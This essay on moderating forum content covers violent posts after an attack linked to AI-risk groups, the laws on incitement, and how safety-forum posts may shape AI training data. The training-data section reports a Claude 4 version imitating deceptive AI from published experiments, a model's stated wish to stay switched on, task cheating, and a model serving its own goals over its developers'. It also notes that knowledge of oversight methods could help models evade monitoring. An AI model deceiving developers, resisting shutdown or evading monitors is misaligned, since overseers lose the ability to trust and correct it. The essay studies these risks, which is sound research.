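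Online commentators soon called Moreno-Gama a PauseAI activist. PauseAI replied that he had joined its public Discord server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. He had held no role, joined no campaign and attended no event. None of the messages explicitly called for violence, but moderators had flagged one as ambiguous and warned him about it. They banned him when they heard of the attack. One moderator began deleting his messages, as moderators usually do after a ban, but stopped when colleagues realised that investigators might need them.

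PauseAI did not say which message had led to the warning. Goldman quotes one from 3 December 2025: "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." Many climate campaigners have put similar words on placards, though the message looks ominous in hindsight. Suppose one of a server's 10,000 members will turn violent, and moderators have a test that flags such a person 50% of the time and a harmless member 1% of the time. The test would flag about 100 harmless members, and anyone it flagged would have about a 1 in 200 chance of being the dangerous one. At those odds, it is reasonable to warn the people flagged but not to call the police about each of them.

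Moreno-Gama was also the newcomer who asked on Stop AI's forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned. After a firm yes, he posted nothing more there, and the attack came several months later. The rule kept him from recruiting anyone on the forum, but it also meant that nobody found out what he wanted to say or tried to talk him out of it. PauseAI's members, however, had two years to influence him, and if the charges are true, that didn't stop him either. If his lawyer is right about the psychosis, any forum's rules may have little effect in a case like his.

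Such rules constrain a group's own leaders even less. In November 2025, OpenAI told staff at its headquarters to shelter in place because callers had told police that Stop AI co-founder Sam Kirchner was threatening to murder people at its offices. He had reportedly suggested abandoning nonviolence during an internal dispute, in which he allegedly assaulted another leader of the group. Stop AI says it removed him in 2025, and he was still missing the following April. His colleagues heard about the change in his views from him directly, so moderating posts would not have made a difference.

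Goldman also reports a broader accusation from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*. She argues that talk of imminent extinction can radicalise young, anxious followers even if nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warns against confusing groups that want regulation with those that want to destroy technology by force. He thinks that ignoring people's concerns can cause resentment, and he cites the Luddites, the English textile workers who turned to violence after being ignored. PauseAI says that without peaceful movements, isolated, desperate people would have nobody urging restraint.

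Frightening forecasts may push a few people towards violence, as Weiss-Blatt argues, but they would do so whether they were true or false, and a forum cannot discuss AI risk without them. For a reader who wrongly believes that an attack would help, such a forecast is what Bostrom calls an ideological hazard, and his remedy for such hazards was more information. A forum that forbids all mention of violence cannot easily explain to its most frightened readers why violence would fail.

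### Where LessWrong draws the line

The attack revived the argument on LessWrong. Mikhail Samin, an advocate of AI safety, had posted a screenshot on Twitter of a LessWrong comment by a man who wanted to use violence to prevent an AI catastrophe. Samin wrote that users had heavily downvoted the comment, but he objected that the site had left it up. In response to the tweet, Oliver Habryka, LessWrong's head moderator, banned Samin from everything he could except LessWrong. Samin disclosed this conflict when he made his case on the forum in May 2026.

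He understood LessWrong to allow all calls for violence, including those that named a target. Most other platforms forbid specific calls, he pointed out, even X, Telegram and Substack, which advertise their tolerance. He wanted LessWrong to keep allowing discussion of when violence is justified, as in self-defence or a revolt against a dictatorship, but to remove specific calls for it. He suggested testing a post by asking whether a sympathetic reader could use it as a starting point for action.

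Habryka replied that he had never proposed to allow everything. The only general policy he has settled on is to permit advocacy in general terms against fairly large groups. If someone announced plans to firebomb a company's office the next day and invited readers to join, Habryka would very likely remove the comment and tell the police what he knew about its author. He would not let people use the site's events map or wiki to organise an attack. He had already disabled private messages for the man in the screenshot, whose profile also advertised for "cofounders" in cybercrime, and thought he would probably ask the man to change the profile. He expected to decide other cases one at a time and build up precedents.

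Samin apologised for misunderstanding the policy and for the fallout. He appreciated the firebombing example and said he had not known about the private messages. This resolved much of the disagreement, but he still wondered why the comment in the screenshot had stayed up, since he did not read it as general advocacy and its author's contact details were easy to find.

Both men would let users organise something violent if the community agreed it was a good idea. Habryka's example was a group of volunteers planning to join Ukraine's defence. The example is sympathetic, but community agreement is a poor safeguard because it would fail in the most dangerous case, a forum whose members had talked one another into an attack.

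### Whether replies do any good

Habryka said that someone who is thinking of doing something crazy should post on LessWrong and hear the counter-arguments. Several users agreed that people who learn about AI risk and conclude that violence is the answer meet immediate and overwhelming objections. Nobody gave an example of a would-be attacker who changed his mind. Samin doubted that anyone could persuade the man in the screenshot, who said he had always been violent, but thought others might be easier to persuade. He thought debating hypothetical cases would help them just as much as debating a call to kill a specific person.

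Samin also noticed that LessWrong's limits on heavily downvoted users make persuasion harder. Someone who argues for violence may post one comment and then have to wait while twenty people reply. People seldom change their minds under those conditions, and the commenter may conclude that the forum has silenced him. Samin proposed separate threads, hidden by default, where the limits would not apply. These would allow a real conversation, but they would also set aside part of the site for people who favour violence.

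Replies to people who advocate violence may matter more for silent readers than for the advocates. Most members of a forum may oppose violence without their opposition being common knowledge, which would require everyone to know about it and to know that everyone else does too. A lonely reader can then suspect that the other members secretly approve of violence and are too cautious to say so. One commenter was hardly worried that advocates would convince LessWrong's readers, but did worry about this suspicion and thought that visible censorship would strengthen it.

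Some invented figures illustrate the argument. Suppose a man who is considering an attack thinks it equally likely that many members sympathise with him and that almost none do. Under a ban, he sees no advocacy in either case, so his estimate stays at 50%. Without a ban, he sees somebody call for violence and other members vote the comment far down. If that would happen 90% of the time on a forum with almost no sympathisers, but only 30% of the time on one with many, he should lower his estimate of the chance that many members sympathise with him to 25%.

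Samin's reply in effect challenges the assumption that the comment would be downvoted only 30% of the time on a forum full of sympathisers. Supporting violence in public is bad for anyone's reputation and may be illegal, so sympathisers would keep quiet, and senior members would disown the idea whatever they thought of it. If the true figure is 80%, the man's estimate that the forum sympathises with violence falls only to 47%. He learns very little from open discussion in that case, though slightly more than he would from a ban. A ban may also do harm by making the forbidden idea more believable, as the basilisk ban did.

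Samin suggested anonymous surveys of established users as better evidence. Such a survey could use the method Chen and Yang used with students in Beijing, in which people report only how many statements on a list they agree with, and some see a list with the sensitive statement added. This would protect people who admitted to an ugly opinion, but it needs a large sample. LessWrong's 2023 survey had 558 respondents. If half of them saw the extra statement, and the number of statements people agreed with had a standard deviation of about one, the estimate would have a standard error of about 8.5 percentage points. The survey could show that sympathy for violence was not widespread, but it could not distinguish 1% from 10%. Asking people directly would give a more precise estimate, but they would answer less honestly.

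### Meeting places, evidence and reputation

Samin worried less about LessWrong's ordinary readers turning violent than about already violent people finding one another there. Anyone looking for allies against AI companies would think of LessWrong early. Some possible targets have good security, so a group might succeed where one person would fail.

Deleting only some comments can still make it harder for people open to violence to find accomplices. If ten such people can all see one another's comments, they form 45 possible pairs. If moderators hide the comments of five, the other five form only ten. There is no report that Moreno-Gama or Kirchner found an accomplice on a forum, so the danger remains hypothetical, though plausible.

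However, someone looking for an accomplice needs a way to be contacted, and moderators can remove that without removing his argument. Disabling his private messages and clearing the contact details from his profile isolates him more than deleting his comment and leaving the profile unchanged. Samin proposed a similar measure, in which people would post about violence from a special kind of account and moderators would check each post for contact details before publishing it. This would create a lot of work for comments that hardly anyone wants on the site. It would also make the people posting them harder to identify, whereas the man in the screenshot had apparently used his real name, and a friend of Samin's had reported him to the FBI.

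The commenter who worried about visible censorship also compared deleting a violent comment to destroying footage from a police officer's body camera, and banning the comment's author to stopping a suspect from talking without his lawyer. The commenter argued that people who intend to commit crimes should be free to incriminate themselves. Another user called the body-camera comparison stretched, because police keep a lot of footage that they never publish. Samin agreed that the evidence mattered and proposed moving such comments into a moderation log or passing them to the police.

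He has the stronger argument. PauseAI's moderator could have destroyed evidence by deleting messages without keeping copies, but a forum can avoid this by archiving messages before deleting them. Even then, deletion loses whatever the author would have written next and any warning to the people he was threatening. Habryka said he would much rather see other communities' threats against him in public, so that he could take precautions. A moderator who removes a threat should still pass it on to its target.

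If Habryka invites people to bring their crazy ideas to LessWrong and then gives their names to the police, the invitation is deceptive. Samin did not mind misleading would-be murderers, but he thought the site should say openly that it might report them. This warning would keep some people away, including a few who could have been talked out of violence. Others might post anyway, since people who plan stupid crimes often announce them.

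The last dispute was about reputation. Samin feared that one successful attack by somebody who had regularly discussed violence on LessWrong would link everyone who worries about AI risk to terrorism. Others answered that a call for violence with a hundred downvotes and a good rebuttal makes the community look better. A third view was that explaining that most members disagree with the bad ones doesn't win over the public. Some users also complained that Samin's screenshot left out the comment's score, although his text had mentioned it. Habryka has considered making it harder to take a screenshot without the score, but has not found a design that looks acceptable.

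PauseAI's experience suggests that moderation gives only partial protection. The group prohibits violence and had warned the suspect, but the press still linked him to it. According to Shapira, prominent people, including the investor Marc Andreessen, treated the Discord messages as damning evidence. Within days, PauseAI could truthfully reply that none of the 34 messages called for violence and that its moderators had acted on the one questionable message. Replying would have been much harder if one of them had openly called for killing Altman and had been downvoted but left visible.

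### What the law requires

Habryka did not want to take his morals from American law, but he thought its threshold for incitement was a helpful guide. He described it as covering calls for imminent violence that succeed. The actual test is a little stricter on speakers, because the violence doesn't have to take place. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court ruled that states may punish advocacy only if it is "directed to inciting or producing imminent lawless action" and likely to produce it. The Court was retreating from its approach in *Dennis v. United States* (1951), a case against Communist Party leaders, where it had treated the gravity of a revolution as making up for its improbability.

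The imminence requirement for incitement is hard to meet. In *Hess v. Indiana* (1973), the Supreme Court protected a demonstrator who had told a crowd that they would take the street later, because he had at most advocated lawbreaking "at some indefinite future time". A post that urged people to kill AI executives and gave their home addresses, but set no date, might therefore not count as incitement, although prosecutors could still try the laws against threats and against soliciting a crime. A forum should remove such a post at once. The test limits when a government may punish someone, and a moderator who applies it will leave up posts that no forum has any reason to host.

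*Brandenburg* concerns the speaker rather than the website. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) prevents websites from being treated as the publisher of what their users write, and protects them when they remove objectionable material in good faith. A LessWrong user was therefore mostly wrong, as far as the United States is concerned, to warn in 2012 that moderators who start deleting posts become legally responsible for those they leave up. Section 230 does not affect federal criminal law, so moderators who knowingly helped to plan an attack could still go to prison.

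Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 places duties on websites themselves, including foreign sites with a significant number of British users. Sites must take proportionate measures to prevent people from encountering "priority" illegal content, which includes threats to kill and encouragement of terrorism. They must also swiftly take down any illegal content they learn about. The measures required depend partly on the provider's size, and fines can reach £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

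Under the Terrorism Act 2006, a statement can encourage terrorism indirectly, for instance by glorifying past attacks in a way that invites imitation. Prosecutors don't have to show that violence was imminent or that anybody felt encouraged. British law counts serious violence as terrorism if its purpose is to influence a government or intimidate the public for an ideological cause, which could well include an attack meant to stop AI. So a post praising the firebombing of an AI company as an example to follow could be legal in California, where LessWrong has its offices, yet British law could require the site to remove it. An argument that violence might be justified in some imaginable case would carry much less legal risk in both places.

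The provisions of the European Union's Digital Services Act (2022) only loosely resemble Britain's, though Samin had gathered from an AI model that they were parallel. The act forbids governments to impose a general duty on websites to monitor what users post. A site generally isn't liable for illegal content if it doesn't know about it or removes it promptly after finding out, and it must give users a way to report such content. Other European laws and those of each member state determine what is illegal. A separate regulation from 2021 gives sites one hour to take down terrorist content after an official order, with an exception for material published for education, journalism or research.

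Article 18 of the Digital Services Act requires hosts with a substantial connection to the EU to promptly tell the authorities when they learn of anything suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. The duty applies whether the host deletes the post or leaves it up.

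## Forum posts as training data for AI systems

A forum post can also do harm without any person acting on it. Companies first train language models to predict very large amounts of text, much of it from public websites, in a stage called pretraining. If that text includes threads about how an AI might deceive its developers, the threads may influence how later models behave.

One worry is that AI systems could learn from forum posts how to evade oversight. Users write in detail about how researchers monitor AI systems and how a scheming AI might avoid getting caught. This information is a hazard to others, much like research that people could misuse, except that the AI itself would misuse it. *The case for removing AI alignment and ML from the training dataset* (2023) proposed that developers leave out documents about how models work inside and how researchers detect dangerous ones. The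 crudest version would exclude LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and machine-learning papers altogether. The paper predicted that leaving out such documents would greatly improve safety while barely reducing a model's general abilities.

A newer worry is self-fulfilling misalignment, the hypothesis that models behave badly partly because their training text describes AI systems as behaving badly. A post could have this effect even if it contained no useful method and was untrue, such as a story about a murderous computer. An untrue post falls outside Bostrom's definition of an information hazard, which covers only true information, but the risk closely resembles his template hazard, in which people copy an example.

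### Turner's essay

In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*, published in March 2025, Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who posts on LessWrong as TurnTrout, hypothesized that training models on text about misaligned AI might make them misaligned. A model that predicts text has to learn how different kinds of speaker talk and act. Companies then turn it into a product by having it continue conversations in which one speaker is an AI assistant. If the AI systems in its training text usually scheme against people, scheming becomes a more likely continuation. Turner wanted researchers to measure the effect in existing models, then compare remedies on small models. If the results still supported the hypothesis, he wanted a company to try the best remedies at full scale.

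Anthropic had already trained one version of its model Claude on invented documents reporting that Claude often cheats at its tasks, and another on documents reporting that it never does. The version trained on reports of cheating cheated more. According to the AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, even simple further training to improve behaviour removed most of the difference.

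Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* reports that, during testing, an early version of Claude 4 sometimes behaved like the deceptive AI in Anthropic's own published experiments. It also mentioned Jones Foods, a chicken company that the researchers had made up. Anthropic thought the likely cause was that the model had trained on public transcripts of the experiments. This is the best evidence that publishing safety research can change a later model, though Anthropic noticed the behaviour and took extra measures to remove it.

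Researchers identified the training passages that most influenced a model's statement that it would rather stay switched on. The top passage was a script featuring HAL 9000, the computer that kills astronauts in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. In the discussion of Turner's essay, Bronson Schoen pointed out that the next passage was about a man dying of thirst who sees a snake. A model can evidently learn about self-preservation from stories about people, so removing the HAL script from the training data might change little.

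Turner himself told Transformer that the problem was still "pretty hypothetical", although he thought the mechanism was probably real.

### Four models trained from scratch

Tice, Radmard and colleagues ran the first controlled test in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters each. Pretraining used 500 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of web text, and a shorter stage called midtraining added 50 billion tokens of mostly higher-quality text. One model got ordinary text. For another, the team filtered out most discussion of AI and replaced it with other documents. The other two got the ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents, including news articles, research papers and science fiction. In one model's artificial documents, AI systems behaved badly, and in the other's they behaved well.

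The team then gave each model 4,174 short scenarios, each with a choice of two actions, one of them misaligned, meaning contrary to what the developers intended. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can make it either follow the developers' goals or secretly serve the model's own.

Of these questions, 2,671 came from articles and podcasts about AI safety. For each one, the team generated roughly 2,800 artificial documents of each kind, covering similar situations. The other 1,503 came from a textbook. The team generated no documents for these, so they test whether an effect spreads to situations the added text did not cover. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before the models were trained as assistants.

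| Training text | Questions matched to the added documents | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

A model that chose at random would pick the misaligned action 50% of the time. So would a model that always chose the first option, because the team presented the options in both orders. The scores of 45% and 51% are close enough to 50% that the models may often have been guessing. The added documents about misaligned AI also made no difference on the held-out questions. Filtering had a clearer effect, including on the held-out questions.

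Adding good examples cut misaligned choices on the matched questions by 36 percentage points, compared with 14 for filtering out bad ones. Many of the good documents describe an AI that considers a harmful action and explains why it won't take it. The filtered data included hardly any AIs facing such a choice, so the model trained on it had few examples to learn from.

All four models then went through the same post-training, which used 2.15 million sample conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers to turn the text predictors into assistants. Afterwards, with a standing instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action on 34% of the matched questions, compared with 9% for the model trained on good examples. The gaps between models may be larger than they would be in a commercial model, because the safety part of the post-training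 mostly covered toxic or dangerous requests and barely covered deception or power-seeking.

The model trained on extra documents about misaligned AI now did better than the ordinary one, with or without the instruction. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has seen more examples of bad behaviour may learn more easily in post-training which behaviour to avoid. If so, a developer who trains against deception may benefit from including some text about deceptive AI.

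This result depends on how the model is trained, however. In a December 2025 draft of *Alignment Pretraining*, the model trained on extra misaligned documents did worse after post-training than the ordinary model. With no special instruction, it chose badly 60% of the time, compared with 46%. The draft's model had seen far fewer such documents, all during midtraining. The later version also found that bad examples could do lasting damage if they came late. Forum posts are scattered through web text, so they more closely resemble documents added throughout training, but a developer who chose a safety forum as high-quality text for midtraining might get the worse result.

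The draft had also reported that harmless extra training, such as coding exercises, undid much of the benefit of post-training. The team withdrew this claim after repeating the test with far more data, and wrote that they had been "mostly reading tea leaves". Each version of the model took about 20,000 hours to train on an H100, an AI chip, so they could not afford to train several copies of each to measure how much the results varied by chance.

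### How much a forum adds

The experiment's filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining text, including safety writing, general discussion of AI, and fiction about villains such as HAL 9000. The experiment therefore does not isolate the effect of forum posts. LessWrong and similar sites might account for most of the filter's benefit or almost none of it. Measuring their share would require training another model with only the safety forums removed.

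The model with extra bad examples trained on about 5.5 billion tokens of them, equivalent to 2.75 million forum posts of 1,500 words each. Together these raised misaligned choices by six percentage points on the matched questions, or about two millionths of a percentage point per post if every post contributed equally. A commercial model trains on much more text, which probably dilutes each post further, although Tice and colleagues leave open whether a fixed amount of text could influence a model of any size.

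Posts about a particular model may matter more than this average suggests. In comments to the AI Futures Project, one expert worried more about research describing how a named model behaves than about writing on AI in general, because a later model might identify with the named one. The Claude 4 incident fits this concern, since a transcript in which Claude deceives its developers gives a later Claude a much closer example to copy than an essay on why AI might be dangerous does.

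Moderators would struggle to identify harmful posts by reading them. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked leading AI models to read a sample of training data and predict whether it would make another model misbehave. On a set where half the cases turned out badly, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 49% of the time and Claude Fable 5 51%, no better than chance. A system built for the task reached about 70%. The datasets were sample conversations for later training, which affect a model far more directly than a single forum post does.

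### Training that overrides background text

Several teams tested in 2026 whether training on documents about good behaviour has a lasting effect. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages, either by following a charter of fair rules or by hiring whoever is cheapest. They trained a model of about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens of documents about the charter. Then they gave it 8,192 examples of assignments in which the fair crew was also the cheapest, so the examples did not show which principle to follow. When the two principles later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

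The team then repeated the experiment but replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones in which the assistant violated the charter by choosing the cheapest crew. The model followed the charter only 13% of the time, though it still discussed and endorsed it in conversation about as much as before. A few examples favouring the charter had the opposite effect on a model trained on documents about profit, which went from choosing the cheapest crew 92% of the time to 46%.

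Similar experiments have given mixed results. According to Baines and colleagues, a team at OpenAI found in March 2026 that such effects tended to disappear when models learned to reason, but a team at Anthropic found in May that the effects could persist through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. In the trading world, reinforcement learning nearly erased the charter's influence on a model that answered without reasoning first.

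If 164 examples can outweigh 190 million tokens of documents, developers can probably also override what a model has learned from gloomy forum posts, provided they train it on situations where the problem shows up. But they can't train it for every situation. Baines and colleagues left two of the charter's rules out of the later examples, and the model still followed them 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had never seen the charter. Background text therefore matters most where later training gives a model no guidance. An attempt to escape human control could be one of these cases, since developers may not foresee it.

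Multiple-choice tests may not reliably predict what a model does in practice. When Chen and colleagues removed suspicious conversations from a real training set, the models trained on the remaining data usually chose better answers on such tests but improved little in open-ended conversations. Tice and colleagues relied on two-option questions, so the large reductions they found may not carry over to real work either.

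### Whether people should stop writing

Some readers have asked authors to keep quiet about the dangers of advanced AI. After the AI Futures Project, a research group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario about those dangers, some readers told the group that the scenario might cause the misalignment it was meant to prevent. The group replied that one more story would have very little effect, and that getting people to think about the future of AI does far more good. It also argued that post-training matters much more than pretraining, since Claude does not act like the Terminator despite all the science fiction in its training text.

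That observation is fair, but it concerns ordinary use, for which Claude has had plenty of training. A reader replied that a model may fall back on characters from its pretraining text in unfamiliar situations, which is consistent with the trading experiment. The AI Futures Project's best argument is that if a superintelligence's behaviour depends on what strangers happen to have posted online, its developers have already failed, whatever the size of the effect. The group compared this to sitting in a self-driving car that picks its destination from everything people have ever written, and begging people not to mention Death Valley.

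Turner does not want people to stop writing either. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, asked him to add a disclaimer to his essay saying that people should still discuss how AI might go wrong. Turner at first thought this was "too much defensive writing". He considered it an empirical question whether such discussion does more harm than good, but guessed that AI risk was worth talking about. He later added a note headed "Intervene on AI training, not on human conversations", and wrote that self-censorship would probably have too small an effect to matter among trillions of tokens.

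Another commenter, Martin Randall, could hardly imagine a world in which this writing had been a mistake. He argued that writing about dangerous AI does no harm if ordinary human text cannot make an AI dangerous, and that if it can, people need to discuss the danger to find out about it. In his view, silence would help only if text about misaligned AI were the sole problem, and *2001: A Space Odyssey* had already made it too late for that. Randall treats the danger as all or nothing, but more bad examples might make a model slightly worse even if some already exist. His argument still explains why silence now would achieve so little.

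People can also write more about AI that behaves well. The AI Futures Project liked the idea and was working on a version of its scenario with a happy ending. Transformer reports that one organisation received $5,000 to explore an "AI fiction publishing house". Tice and colleagues used hundreds of thousands of stories from a group called Hyperstition in some of their experiments. But the early results for fiction were modest. In the December draft, stories about a good AI with an invented name somewhat improved a model's choices when the model was told it was that AI, but short documents about specific dilemmas worked better. A developer can generate millions of those documents in-house, so volunteers who post uplifting stories on a forum are unlikely to add much.

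### Keeping posts out of training data

*Keeping content out of LLM training datasets* describes several options for authors who want to publish a post but keep it out of AI training. A website can use a robots.txt file to ask crawlers, the programs that copy web pages, to stay away. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each publish a name that sites can list in this file to refuse AI training. Listing Google's name does not remove a site from Google's search results. Anthropic's crawler also skips sites that have refused Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that other developers use. The guide found no such instructions from xAI.

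A forum can ask crawlers not to copy its posts, but compliance is voluntary, and Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025) note that few measures can stop a well-funded company determined to copy a site. The forum also has to name each crawler in its request, so a new one may have copied everything before anybody hears of it. GreaterWrong shows LessWrong's posts at a different address, so a request on LessWrong alone would not cover the copies there.

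A canary string is a long, unique code that an author puts in a document so that developers can search for it and leave the document and its copies out of training data. BIG-bench, a collection of tests for language models, includes one in its files because a model trained on the questions gets a misleading score. But some versions of Claude and GPT-4 could reproduce the code, which suggests that their developers had not removed every document containing it. Even so, adding a canary takes an author almost no effort, and a developer who ignores it today could still use it to filter the next model's data.

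Making readers log in or pass a CAPTCHA is more effective. Anthropic has promised that its crawler will not try to bypass CAPTCHAs. But these barriers also keep out search engines and casual readers, including many newcomers to AI safety. Any of these tools could backfire if authors trust it too much and publish details they would otherwise have withheld.

LessWrong has not adopted a general block on AI crawlers. *Should we exclude alignment research from AI training* reported that in 2024 LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the EA Forum did not ask AI crawlers to stay away, and suggested letting authors choose for each post. Users have since asked LessWrong for a checkbox that would let authors do this. Other users want AI systems to have more access. In *Cam's Shortform*, Cam complained that the site was blocking Claude from reading articles. A LessWrong team member replied that this was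 a temporary defence against an aggressive bot, and added, "our robots.txt doesn't block crawlers".

Excluding a post from training does not stop a model from finding it later, since many assistants can search the web. One reply to the 2024 proposal was that people who want to keep a discussion from AI systems should use an encrypted messaging app. That is good advice for real secrets, but excluding other posts from training could still help, because a model that has to look up how to evade a monitor leaves more evidence than one that learned how in training. Researchers can also test a model without internet access. Alek Westover of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, told Transformer that a model without this knowledge would have to work out how to get past security measures, and would be more likely to make a mistake that exposes it.

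Developers are best placed to filter posts out of training data, because they can catch copies from every site and test the results. They can also label stories about harmful AI as bad examples instead of removing them, which may teach a model to recognise similar stories that nobody has labelled. Turner and the AI Futures Project prefer to leave the problem to developers. Writers then have to trust the developers, though, since companies seldom reveal what they filter. Baines and colleagues expected leading companies to have better methods than the publicly available ones they tested, and called for more openness.

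### What safety research would lose

Many researchers hope that AI systems will do much of the work of making later systems safe. Raemon, the LessWrong moderator, commented on Turner's essay that his main use for a slightly superhuman AI would be to align far more powerful ones, and that he could not see how it would do that without knowing how alignment fails. *Preparing for AI-assisted alignment research* proposed giving models even more material than the forums contain, including the editing histories of researchers' documents and recordings of their screens, because finished papers leave out most of the thinking that went into them.

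Ordinary assistants could also be less safe if their training data leaves out the arguments about AI risk. Such a model may readily help a customer build a dangerous system, or fail to recognise deception by another AI whose work it is checking.

Raemon also expected a sufficiently capable AI to rediscover deception by itself. Turner answered that he was worried about training a model to act deceptively, not about it knowing that deception exists. This distinction helps limit how much safety writing is lost to filtering. A developer could keep most of it, add many examples of AI systems that face the same temptations and resist them, and remove only the material that would help a model escape detection. Tice and colleagues suggest a similar mixture. Their example of what to filter is detailed discussion of how researchers monitor a model's written reasoning, since a model that knows these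 methods may be able to tell when someone is watching.

A developer could also train a separate model on the excluded material and let only safety researchers use it. That would preserve the knowledge for people inside the company, but independent researchers would have to ask for access or use a model that knows less about their field.

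## Measures short of deletion

A moderator worried about a post can do several things before deleting it, and the simplest is to write to the author. In *Thoughts on the Scope of LessWrong's Infohazard Policies*, Ben Pace wrote that if somebody posted a design for a pathogen that could kill 1% or more of the world's population, he would first move the post back into the author's drafts, where other users could not read it. Then he would talk to the author and introduce them to people who had thought about such risks. He could imagine the author having reasonable disagreements, but he would remove the material if the author seemed not to care about the damage. The author could still publish it elsewhere, but LessWrong ranks high in search results, and Pace did not want such a design to be easy to find.

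Privately asking an author to withdraw a post suits cases where the post could harm others, few people have seen it, and the author means well. An author who has agreed to withdraw a post has little reason to put it up on another site. A private request also avoids a public scolding like the one that helped make Roko's basilisk famous. But withdrawing the post doesn't remove copies that other sites or subscribers already have. Nobody can count how often moderators make such requests, and an author may not feel free to refuse a moderator who can ban her.

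### Telling a few people first

An author can also ask for advice before posting. A commenter on *Information hazards: why you should care and what you can do* (2020), by Aird and Justin Shovelain, quoted advice that the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch gave on a podcast. Critch told anyone with a possibly dangerous idea to find three trusted people who reason well about extinction, and to ask them about the consequences and whom to tell next. They should then widen the circle slowly, as a software company tries a new feature on a few users first. He advised this even when the danger seemed remote. If 100 people each publish an idea with an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

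Private review suits ideas whose danger is uncertain, because the reviewers may find none. It works badly if the author picks three friends who think like her. Reviewers can also leak the idea, though three people are less likely to let it slip than a whole company.

Relying on private review may also create gatekeepers. Some people working on biosecurity within effective altruism have complained that a few busy senior people decide what is safe to discuss, and that newcomers adopt their conclusions without learning the reasons. One suggestion was a hotline newcomers could text to ask whether something was an information hazard. Pace wrote in 2020 that he had spent some time thinking about how to redesign LessWrong for private vetting.

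Sometimes an author can publish most of an idea and hold back the dangerous part. This works for data hazards but does little for idea hazards. Aird and Shovelain warn authors to check whether readers could reconstruct the missing part.

An author who withholds part of a post can still give that part to people who can use it defensively. Nonlinear's notes quote Gregory Lewis's view that telling the public adds little once the key people know, and that in biology these people are usually few and easy to identify. This is less true of AI because anyone can download an open-weight model, so its developer cannot reach everyone who would need to fix a flaw in it.

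Delay makes sense when something useful will happen in the meantime, such as a software company finishing a patch. Otherwise it only postpones the harm, which may still be worthwhile if the harm is large. The EA Forum's moderators sometimes ask authors to wait before posting personal information about someone. *An update to our policies on revealing personal information* sets out this practice. A user commenting on it objected to suppressing unverified rumours and thought the movement could have benefited from more of them before the scandal at FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of the movement's main donors.

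Unlisting suits attention hazards and posts that would give newcomers a false impression of the forum. It fails once somebody shares the link widely, and it is too weak for a post that contains a working recipe for causing harm. EA Forum moderators may similarly obscure names and other personal details by encoding them in rot13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet. Any reader can decode the text, but a search for the person's name will not find it. One user expected that AI would soon help search engines decode rot13.

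### Content warnings

A content warning leaves the whole post up and lets readers decide whether to read it. Supporters hope that people will either prepare themselves for upsetting material or avoid it. *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings* (Bridgland, Jones and Bellet, 2023) combined the existing studies of whether warnings have these effects. It found 12 suitable reports, according to a summary on Life in Mind, an Australian mental-health website.

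Warnings made no difference to how people felt after encountering the material, but reliably made them more distressed beforehand. In some studies warnings had no effect on whether people looked at the material, and in others they made people more likely to look, which SciTechDaily reports may be a "forbidden fruit" effect. People also tend to learn from warnings that they may feel upset, but not what to do about it. Bridgland's later work suggests that training in managing emotions could help people use the warnings better.

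A label that reads only "this may disturb you" is therefore unlikely to help a reader prone to worry about frightening ideas, and it may make her feel worse before she starts reading. However, the studies concerned material related to bad past experiences, whereas a frightening argument about AI upsets people partly because they think it might be true. A moderator's warning can strengthen that belief, as news of the basilisk ban did for one LessWrong user.

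A better label would name the subject and say what other people think of the argument, such as "This post is about torture by a future AI. Most readers think the argument fails, and the first reply explains why." Readers who know that this subject keeps them awake could skip the post, and those who read on would find the refutation straight away. The meta-analysis doesn't show whether such labels would work. Forums could test them by showing the label to a random half of readers and asking both halves a week later how much they had worried.

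### Why readers can ignore a flag

With warnings, as with other measures, moderators control what people see but not how they respond. In *Robust Content Moderation*, Kominers and Shapiro (2026) worked out what a moderator can still guarantee. In their model, a sender writes a message that may contain information about the world, such as how to build a bomb. A moderator can pass the message on, block it, flag it as false or secretly change it. A reader then acts on whatever arrives. They call moderation "robustly effective" if it changes the outcome in a way the reader cannot undo.

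They show that a moderator can achieve this only by removing information. Suppose the original message is *s*, the moderated message is *m*, and the reader has some procedure *g* that recovers the original, so that

g(m) = s

A reader who would have taken the action *a*(*s*) without moderation can take the same action with it by choosing *a*(*g*(*m*)). When the moderator has only added a flag, *g* means ignoring the flag. The general result covers messages with random elements and follows from work David Blackwell published in the early 1950s.

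Kominers and Shapiro also examined when readers would want to undo the moderation. They proved that if a policy removes no information, there are always beliefs a reader could hold that would make her both willing and able to restore the original outcome. The proof requires a technical condition that holds whenever the number of possible messages is finite. In their example, someone claims that there is no evidence that a vaccine is safe, and the platform flags the claim as false. A reader who thinks the flags reflect the platform's bias learns nothing from this one and acts on the claim as she would have without the flag. Explaining how the fact-checkers work may not help, because she still has to believe that they tell the truth.

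Even deletion is sure to keep information from readers only if it is thorough. A moderator who removes correct instructions for a bomb achieves little if the poster can list the steps in reverse order or if readers can find them on another platform. If the instructions can also be used to make fertiliser, removing them prevents both uses.

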